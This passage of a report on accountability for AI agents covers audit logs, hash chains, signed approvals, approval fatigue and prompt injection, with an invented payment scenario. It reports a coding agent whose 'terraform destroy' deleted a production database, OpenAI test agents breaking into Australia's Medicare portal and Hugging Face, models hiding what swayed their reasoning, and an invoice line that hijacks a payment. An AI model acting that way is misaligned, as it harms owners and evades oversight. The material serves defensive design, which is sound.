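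On February 26, 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind his online courses after letting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, manage his cloud systems. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of the ones it manages in a state file.

Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Fortune (2026) also traced the loss to this setup mistake. It led to the deletion in several steps:

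1. Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates.
2. Grigorev noticed, stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the production systems. Grigorev didn't notice.
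5. The agent decided that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue.

The command deleted the database, network, servers and automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work, and one of its tables had 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

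The agent had permission to run every command. A version check on the database would have passed, because the database hadn't changed. The mistake was in the list of things to delete. Allowing the agent to delete only resources created that evening would have protected the production systems, and so would a ban on deleting databases.

Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent. It had advised him to keep his new project separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Someone with enough access can still switch the protection off, so he now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

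## Audit records and reconciliation

A log of only the commands that Grigorev's agent ran would have shown `terraform destroy` but not the outdated state file that led to it. An investigator therefore needs to know what information an agent used as well as what it did.

### What to record

For Dana's payment, a useful record would contain:

| Item | For invoice 1047 | What it helps an investigator find out |
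|---|---|---|
| Agent | The payment agent's name, process, configuration and model version | Whether the fault began with a change to the agent |
| Principal | Dana | Who asked for the payment |
| Delegation | The token's identifier and permissions | What authority Dana had passed on |
| Policy decision and version | "Permit", under version 31 of the rules | Whether the rules in force that day allowed the payment |
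| Inputs and their sources | Dana's message, version 17 of the invoice, and the supplier register's entry | Where a wrong amount or account number came from |
| Exact parameters | $4,800.00, supplier S-311 and the full account number | What the agent asked for, as opposed to what it was supposed to ask for |
| Result | Accepted, with the bank's own transaction number | Whether the request succeeded |
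| Time | 10:02:11 UTC on October 7, 2026 | The order of events |
| Shared reference | PAY-1047-A | Which entries in other systems concern the same payment |

The log should contain the token's identifier but never the token itself, in case it is a bearer token.

Some proposals go further. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) recommends that every log entry include a cryptographically verifiable link between the agent and its principal, and that records follow a request from the prompt through every later call to the final action. Khoury and Cerda (2026), in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, ask for a standard log format that covers the prompts and how thoroughly a system checked the human's identity. A record of that check would matter if someone had imitated Dana's voice on the phone. Their employer, Pindrop,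 works on fraud detection for phone calls and virtual meetings, so it has a commercial interest in such checks.

### The agent's own account

For Dana's payment, the bank's record shows whether money left the account, and the payment system's record shows what its rules permitted. The agent's application can record everything it sent to the model and received back. The model can also write an explanation, such as "I paid invoice 1047 because it was approved and due today."

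When these records conflict about whether a payment happened, the bank's record is the best evidence. The application's log is the best evidence of what the model had read, because no other system on the company's side handled all of that text. But anyone who controls the application may be able to alter its log.

Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log both their actions and their intent in a way that others can verify. Actions are easier to verify because other systems can record them too. No system can observe an agent's intent directly, so the log would have to rely on the reasons the model generates.

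Those reasons are often incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These percentages don't apply directly to current agents, because newer models have replaced both and answering a quiz differs from making a payment. Still, they show that a model can give a detailed explanation that leaves out what changed its answer. The OpenID Foundation also points to research in which models strategically deceived users or the systems overseeing them.

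Stated reasons are still worth keeping, if the log labels them as the model's own claims. If the payment agent writes that it used "the supplier's new bank details", an investigator knows to look for those details in the invoice. To test whether they caused the payment, the investigator could rerun the step with that line removed from the invoice. This would require the original inputs and model version, and it would take several runs because a model can respond differently to identical text.

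### A hash chain with three entries

Someone who can edit a log might do so to hide a payment. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. A small change to the data produces a completely different value, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value.

Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

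h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry i)

The symbol || means that the computer joins the two pieces of data together. Here is a chain for Dana's payment, with invented four-character hashes in place of real ones, which are usually 64 characters long:

| i | Entry | Calculation | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads invoice 1047 | H(0000 \|\| entry 1) | 3fa9 |
| 2 | Payment system permits $4,800 | H(3fa9 \|\| entry 2) | b27c |
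| 3 | Bank accepts $4,800 | H(b27c \|\| entry 3) | 90e4 |

Suppose an intruder changes the amount in entry 2 to $480:

1. An auditor recalculates the second hash and gets 5d10. The log still has b27c, so the auditor detects the change.
2. To prevent this, the intruder replaces b27c with 5d10. The auditor then calculates the third hash as H(5d10 || entry 3), which gives e81a instead of 90e4.
3. The intruder replaces that hash too. The whole chain is now consistent, and the auditor can't detect the change from the log alone.
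4. If the auditor has a copy of 90e4 from before the change, it doesn't match e81a, and the auditor knows that someone has rewritten the log.

The company therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as an outside auditor. If it does this every hour, an intruder can still rewrite entries made since the last copy. The company can also use the outside copy to detect deletions from the end of the log, which leave a shorter but valid chain.

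### Checking one entry among a million

Suppose the bank has only the latest hash and wants to confirm that one entry belongs to the log. With a hash chain, it needs every later entry to recalculate that hash. For the first of a million entries, the company would have to send the other 999,999, most of which don't concern the bank.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the company would calculate:

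```
a = H(entry 1)    b = H(entry 2)
c = H(entry 3)    d = H(entry 4)

ab = H(a || b)    cd = H(c || d)

root = H(ab || cd)
```

The company gives the bank the root in advance. To prove later that entry 3 belongs to the log, it sends the entry with two hashes, d and ab. The bank calculates c from the entry, cd from c and d, and then the root from ab and cd. If the result matches the root the bank already has, entry 3 was in the log when the company calculated that root.

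Doubling the number of entries in a Merkle tree adds only one hash to the proof for an entry. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps people detect fraudulent website certificates, uses Merkle trees for this reason.

A dishonest company could keep two versions of its log and give the bank the root of one and its auditor the root of the other. Each would receive valid proofs, and they would discover the fraud only by comparing roots.

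### False and missing entries

Neither method shows that an entry is true. If the payment system records "paid" when the bank has refused the payment, a hash chain protects the false entry just as well as a true one. A matching hash also doesn't prove that Dana approved anything. Proving that would require something like a signature.

Neither method shows that the log is complete. If the agent's application makes a payment without logging it, the next entry follows the previous one and every hash is still correct. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because an unlogged action never receives a number.

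The component that carries out an action can reduce this problem by writing to the log first. Before instructing the bank, the payment system could write "about to pay $4,800 for invoice 1047" and stop if the log is unavailable. It would add the result afterward. If an entry had no result, staff would know to check with the bank.

This covers only payments that go through the payment system. The OpenID Foundation suggests sending all of an agent's traffic through one or more central gateways that record it, but calls that bypass the gateways don't appear in their logs. If the agent paid with a forgotten administrator key, only the bank's records might show the payment. To find it, the company has to compare those records with its own.

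### One instruction and two payments

Suppose Dana asks the agent to pay invoice 1047, and the payment system doesn't yet check whether a payment for that invoice is already under way:

1. At 10:02:11, the agent's application sends the request. The payment system permits it, and the bank sends $4,800.
2. A network fault prevents the reply from reaching the application.
3. After 30 seconds without an answer, the application gives up. It logs only requests that receive an answer, so it records nothing.
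4. At 10:02:45, the application tries again. The payment system permits the second request, and the bank sends another $4,800.
5. This time the reply arrives. The application logs one payment, and the agent tells Dana that it has paid the invoice.

The supplier has received $9,600. Each payment was below the $5,000 cap, and together they were within the daily limit. To find the error, someone has to match the four sets of records:

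| Record | First request | Second request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's instruction | Pay $4,800 for invoice 1047 | None | 1 |
| Authorization | Permit, 10:02:11 | Permit, 10:02:45 | 2 |
| Agent's log | None | Paid, 10:02:46 | 1 |
| Bank record | $4,800 sent, transaction 7701 | $4,800 sent, transaction 7702 | 2 |

Dana's instruction and the agent's log each show one payment, so comparing only those two would not reveal the extra $4,800. The bank record shows it, and the authorization record explains it. The payment system received two identical requests 34 seconds apart, but Dana gave only one instruction. The company can now ask the supplier to return $4,800 and correct the application so that it logs every attempt.

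Staff or software must match each payment separately, because totals can agree even when individual payments are wrong. If the agent had also failed to pay a different $4,800 invoice that day, the bank's total would be what the company expected, but one supplier would have been paid twice and another not at all. Some differences are harmless. For example, a bank may record a payment on the next working day if it was made late in the day.

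A payment's result may also change after the agent logs it. If the supplier's account has closed, the bank may return the money two days later, while the agent's log still lists the payment as "paid".

### Making a retry safe

An idempotency key is a unique value that lets a service recognize a repeated request. ("Idempotent" means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once.) The application creates the key before its first attempt and sends the same one with every retry:

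```
POST /payments
Idempotency-Key: PAY-1047-A

{ "invoice": "1047", "amount": "4800.00" }
```

When the first request arrives, the payment system stores the key and makes the payment. When the second arrives, the system finds the key and returns the first payment's result without paying again. If the first payment is still in progress, it tells the application to wait. As with the daily limit, the system has to check for the key and store it in one atomic step.

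With an idempotency key, an application that retries a payment can get the original response. Refusing to pay an invoice already marked "paying" would also prevent the duplicate, but the refusal wouldn't show whether the first attempt had succeeded.

The key must identify the intended payment, not the attempt. If the application creates a new key each time it sends a request, the payment system treats every retry as a new payment. This is a particular risk with agents, because a language model may respond to a timeout by making a fresh tool call. The application should therefore match the new call to Dana's original instruction and reuse the key. The invoice number alone can't serve as the key, because the company might pay a large invoice in two installments.

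The payment system should also refuse a request that reuses a key with a different amount or account. It needs to keep keys for at least as long as an application might retry, because it would treat a deleted key as new.

These measures protect only the connection where the systems use the key. If the bank's reply to the payment system is lost, the payment system likewise has no way to determine whether the payment went through. It should send the bank its own key if the bank accepts keys, and otherwise check with the bank before trying again.

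The company can also use PAY-1047-A as the reference in every log and in the payment details on the bank statement, so that staff can find any duplicate payments the key fails to prevent.

### When the records can't settle the question

Reconciliation may be impossible without shared references. Suppose a supplier has sent two approved invoices for $4,800 each, numbers 1047 and 1052. The bank statement shows two payments of $4,800 to the supplier, with no invoice numbers. The agent's log shows one payment, for invoice 1047.

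The second payment could be a duplicate for invoice 1047, or a payment for invoice 1052 that the agent failed to log. The amount, account and date fit both explanations. The company could ask the supplier, but the supplier has the same bank details and may have assigned one payment to each invoice. Agreeing to treat invoice 1052 as paid might settle the debt but wouldn't establish what the agent had done.

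Shared accounts cause a similar problem. If Dana, a colleague and the agent all log in to the bank as "accounts-payable", the bank's record of a second payment can't show whether the agent retried or the colleague paid the invoice by hand. A reference would help only if each of them used a different one.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Even good records are of limited use until someone examines them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

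OpenAI had asked the agent to research public medical spending as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages released to the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run instructions on the portal's server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

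Information Age gives these dates, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

- **June 19, about 4 to 5 a.m.** The agent gets into the portal.
- **By August 12.** OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally, after a review covering billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- **September 10, 2:42 a.m.** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public.
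- **September 11, 2:12 p.m.** The agency's security team finds the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **September 15.** The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency takes the portal offline at 6 p.m.
- **September 19.** The prime minister's office learns of the incident.

*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an earlier report in Information Age, dates the access to June 18. Both dates may be correct, because 4 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia was 11 a.m. on June 18 in San Francisco. Investigators comparing two logs without time zones could easily mistake one incident for two.

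OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover and document the access, and Services Australia received its first warning after 83 days. OpenAI began the review only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". The government opened an investigation that would also examine why its own systems missed the breach.

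The Hugging Face attack also produced an early warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided that the test didn't need to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

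More logging might not have changed that outcome, since OpenAI had an alert and staff had looked into it. The staff needed better criteria for stopping a test. In the Medicare case, OpenAI evidently had enough records to find the access eventually, but nobody had searched them for it.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized on September 28 for the access and for its handling of the response. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologized to members of parliament. Australia did not specifically require AI companies to report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome such a requirement, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

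In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government had accepted all the recommendations of a review into the case, including mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the published review recommends only that officials consider such requirements and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

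### How much to keep

A log that contains every prompt and document would make investigations easier, but it would also collect a lot of private information. Suppose the payment agent also reimburses employees for medical expenses. Its log would include their receipts, and an engineer looking for a network fault could learn about a colleague's illness. Khoury and Cerda would also log details such as the approver's location and signs that a voice or video is fake. A central gateway would store all of this in one place, making it a more valuable target for thieves.

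The company can reduce the amount of private data in its audit records by storing a document's number, version and hash instead of a full copy. Investigators with permission could then fetch the original and use the hash to confirm that it hadn't changed. This works for invoices in the company's own system, but not for a web page that its owner may edit the next day. The hash would then show that the page had changed, but investigators couldn't recover the text the agent had read. Keeping copies of outside text for a while makes sense, especially since the text may contain an injected instruction.

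An employee may have a legal right to have personal information deleted, but deleting it from a hash chain looks the same as tampering. One solution is to encrypt the information with a separate key, store the encrypted data outside the log, and put only a hash of that data in the chain. Once the company destroys the key and every backup of it, nobody can read the information, and the chain remains valid.

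A hash of the unencrypted information wouldn't provide the same protection. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer could quickly hash them all and find the match.

The company must also decide how long to keep its logs. On September 18, 91 days after the Medicare breach, Services Australia's security team was still checking its logs to see whether the agent had done anything that OpenAI's email didn't mention. If the agency had deleted those logs after 60 days, it would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's account.

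For Dana's company, a reasonable compromise would be to keep the short payment records for several years and the full prompts for perhaps six months. Staff would need a second person's approval to read the prompts, and the system would log each time they read them.

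## Non-repudiation and human approval

Non-repudiation requires evidence that an outsider can check without trusting the party who presents it. The company's logs may satisfy its own auditors, but they may not be enough in court if Dana denies having asked for the $4,800 payment. Because the company wrote the logs, Dana can argue that someone altered an entry or that it was false from the start. A hash chain with an outside copy can help show that the entry wasn't altered, but not that it was true when written.

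### Signatures and shared-key codes

Dana's approval could carry either a message authentication code (MAC) or a digital signature. For a MAC, Dana's device and the payment system hold the same secret key, k:

tag = MAC(k, message)

The payment system recalculates the tag and compares the result with the tag it received. But it could have made that tag itself, as the stockbroker could in Diffie and Hellman's example, so a matching tag wouldn't settle a dispute with Dana.

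For a digital signature, Dana's device uses a private key, and everyone else needs only the matching public key:

signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

The payment system never has the private key, so its operator can show Dana's approval to a judge without being suspected of forging it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* describes non-repudiation as meaning that the recipient can use the signature as evidence to a third party and the signatory "cannot easily repudiate" it later.

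Engineers can't tell from the word "signature" alone which method a system uses. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421) uses the word for both digital signatures and MACs. In an earlier draft on signing web requests, Cavage noted that shared secrets rule out non-repudiation and that TLS, which encrypts ordinary secure web connections, doesn't provide it.

### Control of the key, time and content

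A valid signature shows that someone used the private key. To show that Dana signed, the company also needs a reliable record that the key is hers and good reason to believe that only she could use it. If the key is on a server, Dana can say that an administrator used it. That claim is much harder to make if the key never leaves a chip in her phone and the chip requires her fingerprint before each signature.

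The time of a signature matters too. Suppose Dana reports at noon that someone has stolen her phone. A signature made at 10:02 a.m. probably counts against her, and one made at 3 p.m. probably doesn't. But a thief could set the phone's clock back, and Dana could regret a payment and invent the theft. An independent timestamping service can help by signing a hash of her approval together with the time on its own clock. This proves that the approval existed by then, although she could have made it earlier.

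The company also has to keep exactly what Dana signed, because nobody can check her signature against a payment order that has been deleted or reformatted. It should keep a record of what her screen displayed too, since that may have differed from the data she signed.

### The legal objection

Lawyers have objected to the technical meaning of non-repudiation for decades. In *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, McCullagh and Caelli (2000) pointed out that in law an alleged signatory can always repudiate a signature, either because it is a forgery or because it is genuine but was obtained by fraud. If someone denies a signature on paper, the party relying on it normally has to prove that it is genuine. The technical definitions either shift that burden to the owner of the key or deny the owner any right to dispute the signature.

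McCullagh and Caelli thought a digital signature doesn't prove that the key's owner signed, because a virus could have stolen the key. A witness can watch someone sign a paper document, but a company that issues digital certificates confirms whose key it is and takes no part in the signing.

They read a United Nations model law on electronic commerce as requiring the alleged signatory to prove a forgery, whereas Australia's 1999 law left the burden of proof on the party relying on the signature. They thought neither rule could work on ordinary computers, because the victim of a stolen key couldn't prove innocence under the first and the other party couldn't prove who had signed under the second. They wanted trusted signing equipment, such as the PIN pad in Australian shops, which is secure in itself, so nobody needs to trust the cash register it is attached to.

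*The myth of non-repudiation* (2012), an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, attributed the stronger claims about non-repudiation to some engineers and to the marketing staff of e-signature vendors. Designers had included a single bit in digital certificates to mark a key as suitable for non-repudiation, but that bit can't show who was holding the phone used to sign. A signature is better understood as strong evidence, which a court can weigh against other evidence.

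### What an agent's signature shows

The payment agent can have a private key of its own and sign each request. RFC 9421 lets its application choose which parts of a web request to sign. For invoice 1047, a shortened version might be:

```
POST /payments
Idempotency-Key: PAY-1047-A
Content-Digest: sha-256=:...:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri"
  "idempotency-key" "content-digest");
  created=1791367331;keyid="payment-agent-key"
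Signature: sig1=:...:
```

The `Content-Digest` field is a hash of the request's body, so this signature, unlike a standard DPoP proof, covers the amount and the account number. A signature that leaves out the field can still be valid, so the payment system must require signatures to include it and check that the hash matches the body. The `created` time comes from the application's own clock.

If the payment system keeps the request, it can show an outsider that the agent's key signed an order for $4,800, but the order contains no evidence that Dana wanted it. Draft international guidelines that McCullagh and Caelli quoted distinguish proof of who approved a message's content from proof of who sent it, and the agent's signature is the second kind.

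Some proposals treat the two as nearly the same. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), submitted to NIST by the digital-identity firm SpruceID, says that binding an agent's actions to its credentials and delegation chain provides "a natural mechanism for non-repudiation", because every action leads back to a responsible person or organization. But Dana could agree that she had delegated to the agent and still deny having wanted this payment. A token that permits `payments.create` is consistent with her denial. The company's authorization server also signed that token, so the token is weak evidence in a dispute between Dana and the company.

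### Signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is designed to link a person's approval to the exact purchase. Its central records are mandates, signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google released version 0.2 when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, and AP2's documentation still describes that version.

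AP2 is designed for shopping, so suppose the supplier lets customers pay invoices by card through it. With Dana present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would work roughly like this:

1. The supplier signs a checkout, a record of the goods on invoice 1047 and their price of $4,800.
2. The agent's application prepares two mandates. The Checkout Mandate contains a hash of the signed checkout. The Payment Mandate contains the payee, the amount, the card and the same hash.
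3. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows Dana the details. She approves, and it signs both mandates with a credential on her phone.
4. The application sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks it and returns a payment credential.
5. The application sends that credential and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier. The supplier confirms that the hash matches its checkout and asks its payment processor to charge the card.
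6. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt containing a hash of the mandate they acted on.

Dana can also approve limits in advance and let the agent buy later. She approves "open" mandates, which contain the limits and the agent's public key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists possible limits on payees, amounts, total budget, dates and repeat payments. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it fills in "closed" mandates and signs them with its own key. The receiving companies check the closed mandates against the limits and must refuse the purchase if they don't recognize a limit.

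| Record | Signer when Dana is present | Signer when she is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Supplier | Supplier |
| Open mandates, with limits | Not used | Dana's credential, or the agent's provider |
| Closed mandates, with the exact purchase | Dana's credential, or the agent's provider | The agent |
| Checkout receipt | Supplier | Supplier |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor |

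To prevent an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases, AP2 forbids it to present another until it has received a rejection for the last one. This rule relies on the agent to obey it, but the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the credential provider should keep its own record of used mandates.

### What a dispute could establish

In a dispute, an investigator would check the signatures, recalculate the hash of the checkout, and confirm that both mandates and both receipts refer to the same purchase. The records could then help with some claims more than others:

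| Claim | What the records can establish |
|---|---|
| Dana: "I approved $480." | The amount in the mandate that her credential signed |
| Supplier: "We never offered that price." | The price in the checkout that the supplier signed |
| Dana: "I didn't want to pay this invoice yet." | If she was absent, only whether the payment fell within the limits she had approved |
| Dana: "Somebody else used my phone." | That her credential signed, but not who was holding the phone |
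| Dana: "The goods never arrived." | Nothing about delivery |

The evidence is weaker when the agent's provider signs for Dana. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows this because it is simpler, since users don't need their own credentials, although every receiving company has to trust each provider. The provider must prevent the agent from using the signing key without the trusted surface. But if Dana's dispute is with the provider itself, the digital signature doesn't solve the stockbroker problem, because the provider could have signed the mandate without asking her.

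The Payment Mandate also identifies the payee by an ID, a name and optionally a website, not by bank account. That may be enough for a card payment. If Dana's company copied the design for bank transfers, it would need to add the destination account. Otherwise, a payment to a thief could carry a mandate with the right supplier's name on it.

AP2 does not specify how companies should resolve disputes or how long they should keep the records. It also has no rules yet for an agent that passes a mandate to another agent. A FIDO Alliance group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa now handles further work, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). The group is also considering Verifiable Intent, a framework from Mastercard and Google for a shared record of what users have approved.

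### What the approver has to see

A signed approval is only as informative as the screen that Dana approved. Suppose it reads:

```
payment-agent wants to use create_payment. Allow?
```

Dana could click "allow" and later say, quite credibly, that she didn't know where the money was going. A better screen would be:

```
Pay $4,800.00 to supplier S-311
Account ending 2208 (matches the supplier register)
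Invoice 1047, approved October 5
```

Ordinary code should take these details from the payment request and the company's records. If the language model writes the summary, a hostile line in the invoice could change what Dana reads as well as what the agent does. Her signature should cover the exact request, so that any change to the account or amount requires a new approval.

The data shown to the user can still differ from the data they sign. In an example from AP2, a shopper buys a rabbit for $150, and the request includes the amount in both the data for the confirmation screen and the data for the mandates. The trusted surface needs to check that the two amounts match, since otherwise the shopper could see $150 and authorize $1,500.

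SpruceID recommends that an agent's request for extra permission make sense without the surrounding conversation. This would help a manager who receives the request on a phone and an investigator who reads it a year later.

### Approval by reflex

Even a clear approval screen doesn't help if people stop reading it. Anthropic's programming agent used to ask users by default before running many commands. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

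Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

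An approval is good evidence of what people want only if they would refuse what they don't want. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Even if they approved every command they wanted, they would have been only 1.16 times as likely to approve a wanted command as a dangerous one (1 ÷ 0.864). After 50 prompts, the ratio was at most about 1.05. Approvals given under those conditions are very weak evidence of what the approver wants.

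The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than Dana would. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check. Still, the decline during a session is what one would expect from habit, and an accounts clerk might approve dozens of payments in a day.

NIST compares overloading people with approval requests to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends someone login requests until they approve one. It argues that thoughtless approval undermines the accountability and non-repudiation that companies wanted from human approval. For example, if the log shows that an employee approved every payment an agent made, she can still reply that nobody in her position could have read them all.

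Auto mode's check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It caught 800 that a tester had approved and missed six that a tester had refused, so 110 got past both. In a separate analysis of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of that gap.

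An automated check may therefore be safer than a tired person, but it provides no evidence that a person approved the action. If it allows a payment to the wrong account, the company can show that its software accepted the payment, but not that Dana did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Approving a plan in advance

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to ask Dana about a whole task. NIST mentions "flight plans", which let a person approve an agent's intended actions beforehand. Each morning, the payment agent's application might show her:

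```
Pay today, before 5:00 p.m.:
  Invoice 1047   $4,800.00   S-311   account ending 2208
  Invoice 1061   $2,150.00   S-118   account ending 7740
  Invoice 1063     $900.00   S-204   account ending 1395
Total: $7,850.00
Ask again before any other payment or any change.
```

Dana makes one decision instead of three, or instead of a dozen if the agent would also have asked before reading each record. If she signs the plan, the payment system can compare every payment with it, and an outsider can later do the same. The payment system still has to check whether anyone has cancelled an invoice since the morning.

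There is some evidence that people pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. The comparison is imperfect because a user may reject a safe plan to ask for a different design. I still expect Dana to examine one list of three payments more carefully than a series of separate prompts.

A plan is useful as evidence only if its limits are narrow. If Dana signs "pay any approved invoices this month, up to $100,000", an investigator can establish that she accepted that limit, but not that she considered invoice 1047. The company could combine a narrow daily plan with separate prompts for new suppliers, changed account numbers and unusually large amounts. She might read these prompts because they would be rare. For the largest payments, the company could require a second person's signature,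 in keeping with the accountants' rule on separation of duty.

### Legal responsibility without a signature

Courts attributed acts to people and companies long before digital signatures existed. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", which it defines as programs or other automated means that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the law, two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or read the terms.

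The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved "in any manner". Evidence may include a security procedure such as a digital signature, emails, witnesses, past payments or acceptance of the goods. The official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds.

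The company could therefore owe the supplier $4,800 for goods that its purchasing agent ordered, even without Dana's signature or cryptographic proof of what she wanted. The company's responsibility to the supplier is also separate from Dana's responsibility to the company, and she may have made no mistake.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers many business bank transfers. It allows a bank and its customer to agree on a security procedure for payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer may have to bear the loss from an order that nobody authorized. Exceptions include cases where the customer can prove that the fraud didn't come through its own staff or systems. A company whose agent sent a properly authenticated order to pay a thief's account may find that hard to prove.

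## Prompt injection and how to limit it

Suppose the payment system checks the invoice's approval, the amount and the agent's permissions, but not the destination account. The supplier register lists an account ending in 2208, but the file for invoice 1047 contains an instruction to pay into an account ending in 6631. The agent follows the instruction and sends $4,800 to a thief.

The caller was the real payment agent, and Dana had asked it to pay this invoice. Its token permitted payments, and the amount was below the cap. The log correctly records the agent, Dana and the account ending 6631. But whoever wrote the line chose that account and had no authority over the company's money.

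### Direct and indirect injection

The line in the invoice is an indirect injection because it reached the agent in data. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the agent's own input. For example, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds text meant to trick it into offering a large discount.

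Limiting an agent to its user's permissions is a good defense against direct injection. If a customer may not set prices, a chatbot with only the customer's permissions can't set them either. The same limit does little against indirect injection, because the user is the victim and the agent already has the user's authority.

The two can also overlap. If Dana copies text from a website into her request without noticing that it contains an instruction, the agent receives an outsider's instruction as part of her message. Many defenses trust everything in the user's message, so they don't protect against this.

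### Why models confuse instructions with data

An agent's application labels each message in the conversation as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. It then joins the messages and their labels into a single string of text for the model, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Developers can train a model to give Dana's request more weight than the text of an invoice, but this is a learned tendency that nothing outside the model enforces.

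Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values to the database separately, so the database never runs a value as a command. Language models have no comparably reliable way to separate instructions from data.

A model can't simply ignore every instruction in a document either. An invoice may ask the customer to quote a reference number, and Dana would want the agent to do so. The same sentence, "Please use our new account", could have been written by the supplier or added by a thief.

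### The confused deputy

Hardy described a similar problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

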